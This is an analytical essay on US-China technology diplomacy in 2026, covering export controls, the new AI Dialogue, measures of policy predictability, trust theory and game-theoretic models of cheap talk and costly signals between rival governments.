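# Policy predictability as a goal of technology talks between rival states

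## The policies at issue and the channels through which the United States and China discuss them

Policy predictability is how accurately one government can foresee the content and timing of another's policy and how officials will apply it. The United States and China often cannot foresee each other's technology policies, and each tends to prepare for the worst. Frequent meetings have not obviously changed this. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

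Officials defend regular talks as a way to prevent misunderstanding, but talks could do that and still leave each government unable to predict the other's next rule. Whether talks make policy more predictable depends first on the kind of policy and on whether the participants are the people who make it.

### Export controls, civilian rules and military policy

An export control forbids the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence for it. To get a licence for a particular sale, the exporter names the item, the buyer and the use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Officials can grant licences freely or hardly at all without changing the published rule, so the rule alone does not settle how much can be sold. A current example is Nvidia's H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November remained the most advanced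 chip that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own chip industry.

Company blacklists restrict trade with named firms rather than in particular products. The main American one is the Entity List. Anyone shipping goods under US jurisdiction to a listed firm generally needs a licence, and officials often review applications with a presumption of refusal. A committee drawn from several departments votes on additions, and a firm normally learns of its listing when the notice is published.

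An interim final rule is a regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, though the agency may later amend it in response to them. Ordinarily, a US agency publishes a draft, collects comments and then issues the final text, which gives companies and foreign governments months of warning. US law exempts export controls from this procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, used an interim final rule for its broad chip restrictions of October 2022.

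The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications with BIS, and disagreements can go up to the president. On chips for China, the president seems to have the final say. AsiaOne reported that Bessent credited the H200 limit to Trump's "very firm line" and, when asked about a rift between Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, said that all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. If the departments disagree and the president decides late, American officials at the talks may not be able to tell their Chinese counterparts what the rule will be.

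In Beijing, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls under a 2020 law. It grants licences, publishes control lists by announcement and keeps lists of foreign companies with which Chinese firms may not trade freely. MOFCOM's formal authority over the system is shared with the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, and outsiders can rarely tell how far the party leadership has settled a measure before MOFCOM announces it. Washington worries most about the controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In a video call in early November, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pressed Vice Premier He Lifeng for "concrete actions" on past commitments about rare earths, while the Chinese side complained of American restrictions, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls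 for more balanced US-China trade ties*.

Civilian regulation covers what companies may offer the public and what they must do beforehand. In China, a company that offers the public a chatbot or an image generator generally has to file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The United States has no equivalent national filing system, and much of its AI law comes from individual states. Such rules matter to a foreign government because they determine whether its own companies can enter the market and how much testing the other country's models undergo before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two governments should discuss next, Gilad Abiri proposes the duties of developers before they release a system. In Shenzhen,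 President Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Military AI policy comes in directives and doctrine. A directive specifies who must approve a system and which decisions humans must still make. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Doctrine describes more broadly how forces plan to use a capability in combat, and much of it is secret. China has set out positions on military AI at the United Nations but has published no comparable directive. Even when a directive or doctrine is public, a rival can seldom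 check how the military applies it.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first talks between the two governments devoted to AI were held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to them at their California summit in November 2023. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a department head from the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, which Washington had refused to negotiate over. In August 2024, the Chinese account of a meeting between Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, mentioned a second round at a suitable time. Neither government announced a date or said publicly why not, probably mainly because each wanted to discuss subjects the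 other preferred to avoid. Biden left office in January 2025, as did the American officials who had run the talks.

### The agreement of September 2026

AI returned to the official agenda through the trade talks. On 20 September 2026 Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit, and Bessent told reporters that the meeting had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later a MOFCOM spokesman described a "first dialogue on AI" at the eighth round of the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva.

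The summit that followed produced two texts. The White House released the American one, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on 25 September. Xinhua published the Chinese one, a list of eight outcomes, the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are nearly the same.

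| Point | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

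"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In technical writing the term usually means a system far beyond human ability, and reading it that way would make the agreement seem much narrower than it is. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list does not include that commitment, and Chinese officials did not adopt the term. On 28 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing the technology, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). When Bessent spoke of superintelligence in a November speech, the Chinese state news agency used "artificial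 intelligence" in its report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

The difference in vocabulary is probably harmless, since officials on both sides know what the other means. It is more concerning that the two governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a word. The difference between "by" in the American text and "in" in the Chinese one is also small, but a meeting in October would have fulfilled only the American text. Neither AI passage mentions export controls, and none of the eight Chinese outcomes names them. Export controls are covered, if at all, through the extension of an earlier trade arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur.

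### The channels as they stand

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the new bodies on 10 November 2026, at the annual dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. Bessent said that the United States wanted to depend less on China without cutting economic ties, and he explained the purpose of each body. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

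According to Bessent, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the AI Dialogue exists to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This remit covers safety practices and does not oblige either side to discuss upcoming chip rules.

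Neither government has published a list of delegates, an agenda or a timetable beyond the exchange due in November. The discussions are high-level for now, because the September exchange took place within talks that a vice premier and two US cabinet members conduct. MOFCOM, which runs China's export controls, is part of the consultation mechanism that houses the Dialogue. On the American side, however, Bessent of the Treasury has been the public face of the AI talks, while BIS, which answers to Lutnick, writes the chip rules.

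The channel for AI incidents is a separate commitment, a direct line for either government to alert the other to a serious event involving one of its models. Bessent worked on it personally in the weekend talks before the September summit. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week after the speech. Berkowitz had already found it unclear which incidents would qualify.

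The Board of Trade and the Board of Investment date from Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The Board of Trade has the more concrete task of picking about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for lower tariffs. That limit all but excludes advanced chips, so the board is a forum for predictable tariffs on ordinary goods. A working group deals with barriers to farm trade. The White House said in September that the board had started operating that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, puts its first meeting on 13 November. Both can be true if "operating" meant preparatory work. The governments have not announced final tariff cuts, and public reports do not give the board's members or meeting schedule. Ministers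 handle the surrounding trade talks, as in Greer's call with He.

The Board of Investment is the only one of these bodies that Bessent explicitly linked to predictability. He described it as a structured forum for market access for American companies in China and for "increased predictability for Chinese companies". This predictability is meant for investors, who want to know whether an American authority will block a purchase or reopen an old approval. It does not directly help a Chinese ministry that wants to know what BIS will restrict next year. The Chinese list of outcomes does not name the board and refers only to "other mechanisms", although the MOFCOM spokesman had mentioned an investment council two days earlier. There is no public account of who sits on the board or how often it will meet.

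The defence talks are older and separate. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks bring together a deputy assistant secretary of defense and a senior Chinese officer, usually about once a year, to discuss policy and planned contacts. Under a 1998 agreement, naval and air officers also meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China suspended both sets of talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them after the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023. Any channel that one side can suspend in protest carries the same risk. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to a sentence that follows the eight outcomes in the Chinese list. The sentence does not mention AI or give a date, and the contents of the memorandum are not public.

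### The exchange due in November

A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that the two sides had very little time in September and planned to take up specific problems at the November meeting, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster. The post named a shared system for grading AI risks and the scope and deadlines of incident reports as likely subjects. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told an October panel that one meaningful result would be to "turn this into a structured ongoing dialogue", China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported. On the same panel, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the official track was valuable because Chinese officials need a signal from the top before they can engage at all.

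Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the Dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there. Afterwards, Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but conceded that the two leaders had not defined "minimum". In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither that account nor Bessent's reported remarks mentioned a session of the AI Dialogue. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that there was no progress on disputes over chips and export controls.

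Five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. By early December, there seem to have been no reports of a separate session of officials. Officials may have met without saying so, or they may have postponed the meeting. The most likely explanation seems to be that the governments regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised, which the loose wording of the September texts would allow, though the evidence for this is mostly the absence of public information. In that case, the grading of risks and the rules for incident reports would be left for a later meeting, for which neither government has announced a date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they have yet to approve the tariff cuts.

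## What predictability means, how it can be measured and how it differs from trust

A government can misjudge the content, timing or application of a rival's next rule. Chinese officials might expect a new American chip control but be wrong about which chips it covers. They might predict the chips correctly but get the date wrong by six months, or predict both correctly and misjudge how many licences BIS will grant. In a World Economic Forum column (2019), economists similarly describe uncertainty about American economic policy as covering what officials will do and when, who will make or carry out the policy, and what its economic effects will be.

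Predictability in this sense has little to do with restraint. If the United States tightened its chip controls every October, Beijing would dislike the policy but could plan around it. Predictability also depends on the observer. American chipmakers talk regularly with the US Bureau of Industry and Security and can probably foresee its rules better than China's Ministry of Commerce can.

### Undisclosed, undecided and unclear policy

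Undisclosed policy is a decision that officials have made but keep private. Over a weekend in August 1971, President Richard Nixon and a few advisers agreed at Camp David, the presidential retreat, to put a 10% surcharge on dutiable imports. Foreign governments did not know about the decision for a day or so, until Nixon announced it on television on the Sunday evening. *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty* (Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an unanticipated policy shift. The American chip restrictions of October 2022 were probably undisclosed for longer, since the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote them without publishing a draft.

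Undecided policy is different because there is nothing yet to disclose. In the 1990s, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress voted every year on whether to revoke China's ordinary tariff rates, and the House of Representatives passed the bill three times (Handley and Limão, *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, 2017). Even a fully candid American diplomat could not have told Beijing in January how the summer vote would go.

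Policy is unclear when a government has published a rule but outsiders cannot tell how it will work in practice. The Trump administration imposed another round of tariffs in the summer of 2026, and opponents challenged them in court, according to Chatham House's *Trump's summer of tariffs means trade uncertainty is here to stay* (2026). Importers knew what the tariffs were but not whether the courts would uphold them. An example closer to AI is the licensing of Nvidia's H200 chip, which depends heavily on how officials use their discretion.

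Talks are most likely to help when a policy is unclear. The officials who apply a licensing rule usually know which buyers and uses worry them, and they often lose little by explaining it, although some will want to keep their discretion. If the uncertainty is about how a court will rule, talks cannot resolve it. When a policy is undisclosed, officials have the information but are often reluctant to share it, because a warning gives companies time to stockpile. When a policy is undecided, they can describe the options, the timetable and who will decide, which should improve a rival's forecast but cannot make it certain. To go further, the two governments would have to negotiate a limit on the decision itself rather than only exchange information.

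An outside government often cannot tell whether a policy is undecided or has been decided but not disclosed. The public record does not show which was true of the American chip measure that came just before the Shenzhen summit while officials were preparing the meeting. Chinese officials who assume that a decision is being withheld will take "we have not decided" as evasion, even when it is true.

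### Measuring foresight

The crudest measure of predictability is how many days' notice the other government gets before a policy takes effect. This is easy to count but can mislead. In October 2000 Congress passed a law giving China permanent normal tariff rates once it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). The change took effect on 1 January 2002, almost fifteen months later, which looks like generous notice. But the change remained in doubt after the law passed, as the accession negotiations dragged on, a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane, and Congress voted again in the summer of 2001 on whether to revoke the rates. Counting days can also understate predictability, as when a government gives no notice of a rule that everyone expected.

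Forecast accuracy comes closer to the definition. Suppose that analysts at MOFCOM write down every month the probability that BIS will publish a new chip control in the month ahead. The Brier score is the average squared error of such forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the analysts gave, and o is 1 if the control came and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero. Analysts who always say 50% score 0.25, because they are off by 0.5 every time. If talks let them say 80% in months when a control comes and 20% in other months, they are off by only 0.2 and score 0.04.

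The example somewhat overstates the benefit of the talks because it assumes the analysts are on the right side of 50% every time. Analysts with that record should give forecasts closer to 100% or 0%. If their 80% and 20% forecasts were well calibrated, they would be on the wrong side of 50% one time in five and score 0.16. If what they hear at the talks misleads them more than 35% of the time, they score worse than the 0.25 they would have got by staying at 50%.

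Always saying 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. If new controls come in one month out of ten, an analyst who knows only that frequency and says 10% every month scores 0.09, so forecasts would have to score lower than that to show that talks had helped. A separate set of questions could cover how controls are applied, such as whether BIS will approve at least half of the H200 license applications that companies file in a given quarter.

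The main problem is a lack of data. Ministries do not publish forecasts of this kind, and major chip rules are so rare that even a ministry that scored its own forecasts privately would need years to distinguish better information from luck. It would also have to allow for quiet periods such as truces, when "no new control" is a safe forecast and scores improve whether or not anyone has learned anything in meetings.

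Economists have mostly worked from newspapers instead. The *Trade Policy Uncertainty (TPU) Index*, by Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues, is based on the share of articles in six American newspapers and the *Guardian* that contain both a trade policy term, such as "tariff" or "import duty", and a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "risk" or "unclear". The series goes back to 1960, and a value of 100 means that 1% of that month's articles contained both, according to the index's web page. The value for August 1971, the month of Nixon's surcharge, is about 96.

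The same economists built two other measures. They searched transcripts of companies' earnings calls for mentions of uncertainty about trade policy. About 3% of firms in each industry mentioned it in 2009, and close to 30% of durable goods makers did by the end of 2018. They also estimated how much tariff rates fluctuate, but this measure cannot capture threats and negotiations that never lead to a change in tariffs. They estimate that the rise in uncertainty in 2018 lowered American business investment by roughly 1 to 2%.

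Current readings of trade policy uncertainty depend a good deal on the index. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* (2026) reports the Caldara index on a scale of 0 to 100, with the record month of April 2025 set at 100. By October 2026 it had fallen to 17. The trade policy series in the *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* by Baker, Bloom and Davis, which draws on more than 2,000 American newspapers, rose from 195 in October 2024, just before Trump's re-election, to 2,584 in February 2025. In September 2026 it stood at 1,401, still about seven times its level before the election. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of comparison, since almost any month is low relative to April 2025.

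Baker, Bloom and Davis publish a Trade Policy Uncertainty Index for China, using a method by Davis, Liu and Sheng. It fell from 757 in November 2025 to 324 in February 2026. The index is based on two newspapers, the *People's Daily* and the *Guangming Daily*. The Communist Party controls both, so the index partly measures how much uncertainty the party allows them to report.

None of these indices is a good measure of whether Beijing can foresee American chip policy. The search terms of Caldara and colleagues do not include export controls, licences or semiconductors, so an article about a surprise chip rule counts only if it also uses one of the trade terms. Their list of uncertainty words includes anything beginning with "predict", so an article reporting that tariffs had become predictable would push the index up. Above all, the indices count what journalists write about, which may have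 little to do with how wrong a foreign ministry's predictions were. High readings also do not reliably mean less trade. The World Bank expects global trade to grow by 4.6% in 2026 despite record uncertainty in 2025, largely because of demand for goods used in AI.

### The end of a tariff threat

The best evidence that predictability matters in itself comes from China's entry to the WTO in December 2001. The United States had charged its ordinary tariffs on Chinese goods since 1980, subject to renewal each year. In 2000 these tariffs averaged 4%, but the average would have been 31% if Congress had revoked China's right to them. WTO entry ended that yearly threat while hardly changing the tariffs, which allowed Handley and Limão to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the tariffs.

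They measured the threat industry by industry, as the share of profit that a Chinese exporter would lose if the higher tariff came in:

loss = 1 − (T₁ / T₂)³

T₁ is one plus the ordinary tariff, and T₂ is one plus the threatened tariff. The exponent reflects how readily customers switch to other products when prices rise. At the average tariffs, the loss is 1 − (1.04 / 1.31)³, or about half of the exporter's profit. If fear of revocation had been holding exporters back, the industries with the most to lose should have grown fastest once the fear was gone. Between 2000 and 2005, exports did grow by 19 log points more (about 21%) in the more exposed two-thirds of industries than in the least exposed third.

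Several checks support this reading. Handley and Limão found no such pattern in China's exports to the European Union and Japan, which had made no such threat, or in American imports from Taiwan, which joined the WTO within weeks of China but had never faced an annual vote. The effect appeared only in industries where a firm must spend heavily before it can start exporting. Such firms have a reason to wait, because they cannot get the money back if the tariff jumps a year later. Using a model of the whole economy, Handley and Limão estimated that the end of the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38%, which is roughly a third of the growth over the period.

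The estimate may be too high. Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl, in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, attribute much of the growth after 2001 to a delayed response to earlier changes, especially the tariff cut of 1980, because trade adjusts slowly to reform. Stockpiling also complicates the estimate. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, find that firms built up stocks when they feared a tariff rise, so trade could hold up before a threatened measure and drop afterwards even if the measure never came. In addition, entry in 2001 both narrowed the range of tariffs that exporters had to consider and lowered the average they could expect. Only the narrower range concerns predictability, and Handley and Limão attribute a large part of the effect to it.

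A law and a treaty ended the threat of a 31% tariff, so after 2001 there was no annual vote to forecast. To bring the tariff back, Congress would have had to pass a new law, and China could have taken the United States to the WTO and retaliated. By contrast, a dialogue can give a rival more information about an upcoming decision, but it leaves officials as free to act as they were before.

Handley and Limão also estimated the effect of the threat for each year from 1996 to 2001 and found that it barely changed. They concluded that minor changes in legislation or in relations between the two countries had not significantly altered what Chinese firms believed about the risk. Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton exchanged state visits in 1997 and 1998. Handley and Limão did not set out to test the effect of summits, and exporters may miss things that governments notice. Still, the result is weak evidence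 against the idea that better relations make policy more predictable while a government keeps the power to change it.

Commitments can also fail. Since 2018 the United States has raised tariffs on many Chinese goods well above the ceilings it accepted at the WTO. No comparable commitment covers advanced chips, because WTO rules allow members to restrict trade for reasons of national security.

### Trust

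A government can learn to predict a rival's actions without coming to trust it. Trust is a willingness to leave one's interests exposed to another's choices, in the belief that those choices will not harm them. Scholars disagree about where that belief comes from. The political theorist Russell Hardin held that I trust you when I think you have your own reasons to take my interests into account, typically because you want our relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest.

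In *Building Trust*, Hoffman starts from governments' fears of domination by outsiders and defeat by political opponents at home. He argues that trusting relationships grow out of agreements that protect governments against both, by giving them a voice in joint decisions and concessions that soften domestic opposition. On this view, a government needs little trust to sign the first agreement, because the agreement itself protects it.

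Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than take advantage. In its game-theoretic model, a state cooperates when that belief is strong enough. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, arming while the other holds back is worth 2, a race in which both arm is worth 1, and being caught unprepared is worth 0. If the rival will hold back with probability t, restraint is worth 3t on average and arming is worth 2t + (1 − t), so restraint is better when t is above one half. A state needs more trust when it has more to lose from being caught unprepared. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, t has to be above five-sixths.

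Better information can raise or lower trust. A state that learns its rival intends to take advantage of it will forecast the rival's behavior more accurately but trust it less. In Kydd's theory, states that mistrust each other enough may attack first, so more accurate forecasts do not necessarily reduce tension.

Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, who study the security dilemma, are more doubtful that information can settle the matter. The dilemma is that a government cannot be sure whether a rival's weapons are for defence or attack, and the rival is equally unsure about the government's own precautions. Booth and Wheeler regard this uncertainty as permanent. They think leaders can reduce it but must at some point decide whether to take a risk on the other side, and that trust makes taking that risk possible.

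Trust and predictability can therefore come apart, and there are historical cases of all four combinations.

| | High predictability | Low predictability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | The Nordic countries' open borders, 1958–2015 | Japan and the United States, 1971 |
| Low trust | Cuba and the American embargo, 1962–2014 | China and the United States, October 2025 |

In 1958 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden stopped checking passports at their shared borders, so each relied on the others to check people arriving from elsewhere. The arrangement ran with few surprises until Sweden brought back border checks in November 2015. Such relations are most common among liberal democracies, which rarely if ever fight one another. Urban (2014), in *Imagined Security*, looks for the explanation in trust and a shared identity.

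Japan's experience in 1971 suggests that a state can trust an ally whose policies it cannot predict. In July, Nixon announced a visit to Beijing with almost no warning to Tokyo, and a month later he imposed an import surcharge that hit Japanese exporters hard. Japan continued to depend on the United States for its defence, though this may be poor evidence of trust, since Japan arguably had no alternative to the alliance. But Japanese leaders did not conclude that Washington would abandon them in a war, which is the risk that matters here.

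For Cuba, the United States was a predictable enemy. Havana had good reason to think that Washington wished its government harm, and each year it could be nearly certain that the embargo would last another year. Probably the biggest surprise was a friendly one in December 2014, when the two governments announced, after secret talks, that they would restore diplomatic relations.

China and the United States had neither trust nor predictability in October 2025. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies reported that the trade war had escalated again despite a partial truce (BOFIT, 2025). China announced new export restrictions on rare earths, and the two governments still disagree about whether China had given advance notice.

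Even if all trust involves prediction, a government can forecast a great deal about a rival, including its hostility, without trusting it. Cuban officials, for example, forecast the embargo well and trusted Washington very little. Hardin and Kydd more or less treat trust as a prediction, but only about whether the other side would take advantage of an opening. Balzacq (2022), in *Renewing the Study of Trust in World Politics*, argues that trust also has an emotional dimension. If that is right, two governments with identical forecasts could still trust a rival to different degrees.

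It is unclear whether predictability between rivals can last without any trust, partly because governments change. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, an E-International Relations essay on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations, quotes the point that two states can be confident about each other's present intentions and still be unable to rule out radical domestic change. Rivals that seem not to trust each other may also be relying on another kind of trust. *The Dark Matter of World Politics* (Ku and Mitzen, 2022) distinguishes trust between leaders from "system trust", a more diffuse confidence in the international system. *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, a forum in the *International Studies Review*, considers how far trust can grow out of conflict. If it can, a long and stable rivalry could be a source of trust.

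Trusting a rival's current government does not help to foresee the next one, so trust does not address the worry about domestic change. Confidence in the system might address it better, but this differs from trusting the rival, since a government could have such confidence while expecting the worst from the other side.

Governments can inspect much of what makes a rival predictable, such as its laws, interests and past behaviour, and design arrangements on that basis. Stiles's *Trust and Hedging in International Relations* examines how Europe's microstates have dealt with their partners over several centuries. It finds that most of them hedge, agreeing only to arrangements that include protections such as opt-out clauses. This suggests that relations can last without much trust, though the lesson for rivals is limited because the microstates' partners are mostly friendly neighbours. Needing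 personal trust between leaders would be a problem for rivals, because it may be hard to achieve. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-4*, a set of reviews of Wheeler's later book *Trusting Enemies*, notes that only one of the book's three cases led to both a bond of trust between leaders and an agreement.

The objection holds for one kind of information, a private statement about undisclosed policy. If an American official says in a meeting that BIS plans no new chip rule this quarter, the Chinese side has no published text to check it against. It has to believe the official on this point, even if it doesn't trust the United States in general. Whether it should depends on what the official would gain by misleading it, and on whether the statement is cheap talk, which a government can make without consequence, or a costly signal, which a government planning a new rule would avoid.

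## When a rival can believe what it is told

If a new chip rule is coming this quarter, an American official may have good reason to privately assure China that none is, so that Chinese firms don't stockpile chips before it takes effect. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016), a review of research on diplomatic communication, describes the same problem in war, where a leader who plans to attack wants the victim unprepared. In 1716 the French diplomat François de Callières advised making a threat just before striking, so that the other prince would have no time to find allies.

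Governments also have reason to exaggerate. A government that would give way under pressure often overstates its determination, hoping it will never have to give way. Washington might hint that its next chip control will be harsher than the one it plans, to discourage Beijing from restricting rare earths.

Both kinds of statement are cheap talk in the game theory sense, but a rival can still learn something from them if the two governments' interests overlap enough. Washington might want Beijing to worry, for example, but not so much that Beijing cuts off rare earth exports at once.

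### A worked example of cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a speaker knows something that a listener does not and sends a message about it. The listener then chooses an action that affects them both.

Suppose the speaker is a government planning an export control. The severity of the control, s, is a number between 0 (trivial) and 1 (a total ban), and the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The listener chooses a level of preparation, a, and wants it to match the severity. The speaker wants preparation to be 0.1 higher than the control warrants, because it hopes that a worried rival will hold back restrictions of its own. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants:

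listener's loss = (a − s)²

speaker's loss = (a − s − 0.1)²

The listener cannot simply believe an exact figure. If it did, a speaker planning a control of 0.5 would announce 0.6. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would start adding 0.2, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

Vaguer messages can work. Suppose the speaker says only "mild" or "severe", and says "mild" whenever the severity is below some cut-off x. A listener who hears "mild" knows that the severity is between 0 and x and prepares for the midpoint, x/2. After "severe" it prepares for (1 + x)/2. At the cut-off itself, the speaker must be indifferent between the two words, or it would want to use one of them more often. It wants preparation of x + 0.1 there, so that level has to be halfway between the listener's two responses:

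x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

This gives x = 0.3, so the listener prepares 0.15 after "mild" and 0.65 after "severe". At a severity of 0.3, the speaker wants the listener to prepare 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. At a severity of 0.25, it wants 0.35, which is 0.20 away from the response to "mild" and 0.30 away from the response to "severe", so it truthfully says "mild". The speaker would like the listener to prepare a little more, but its only available lie, "severe", would make the listener prepare far too much.

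The two words tell the listener a good deal. The variance of a uniform range is its width squared divided by 12, so the listener starts with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. It hears "mild" 30% of the time and "severe" 70% of the time, which leaves an average variance of

0.3 × (0.3² / 12) + 0.7 × (0.7² / 12) ≈ 0.031

That is a reduction of about 63%. With a bias of 0.1, a third word would not help. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, shows that neighbouring ranges must differ in width by four times the bias, so three ranges do not fit between 0 and 1. They would fit if the bias were halved to 0.05.

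A larger bias leaves less room for honest talk. With two messages and a bias of b, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2b, so the "mild" range shrinks to nothing when the bias reaches 0.25. At that level or above, the speaker would say "severe" whatever it was planning, and the listener would learn nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that talk is also uninformative when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

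Talk may be uninformative even when the bias is small. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listener is then right to ignore them. The words are only a convention, and Dean points out that the names of football teams would work as well. Officials therefore have some reason to spend early meetings on definitions.

"Mild" is the more precise message in this example because it goes against the speaker's temptation to exaggerate. A government that fears stockpiling is tempted to understate, since it wants its rival to prepare too little. If it wants preparation 0.1 lower than warranted, the cut-off moves to 0.7. A warning of a severe control is then fairly precise, while a reassurance could mean anything from 0 to 0.7. The American official's assurance about next quarter is therefore the kind of statement that China should discount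 most. The model also assumes that the listener knows whether the speaker is tempted to exaggerate or understate, but Chinese officials may not know whether their American counterparts are more worried about stockpiling or about rare earths.

The speaker loses too. Its average loss is the remaining variance plus the square of its bias, or about 0.041. If it could commit in advance to revealing the exact severity every time, its loss would be only 0.01. A government can therefore gain from making its word more credible, even though it will sometimes be tempted to distort the truth slightly.

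### Commitments, reputations and inferences

A leader can gain credibility by sending a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by taking an expensive step up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. Suppose a president publicly promises no new chip controls before July. A president who means to keep the promise risks little, but one who plans to break it gains something while Beijing is unprepared and is then punished at home. If the punishment outweighs the gain, a false promise is not worth making, so Beijing can believe the president.

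The political penalty for breaking a promise would probably not be high in this case. Research on audience costs has mostly dealt with threats, where a leader who backs down looks weak. Congress might well applaud a president who broke a promise of restraint towards China, although chipmakers would complain. Vague promises bind leaders even less. Trager reports an experiment in which the audience cost grew with the specificity of the threat, and the "minimum guardrails" that Trump described in Shenzhen are very vague. Trager also cites a wide range of work that questions how much audience costs matter in real crises.

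In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found in experiments that costly signals improve credibility when the costs are high. Outside the laboratory, a rival can notice the cost and still misread the message. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Katagiri and Min write in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) that many Soviet leaders concluded the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

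If promises are credible because of audience costs, a promise made at a single summit is more credible than one made at a regular meeting of officials, because the leaders make it themselves while the press is watching. Officials meeting in private create almost no audience cost, but they can help by turning a summit promise into a published text precise enough for outsiders to notice a breach.

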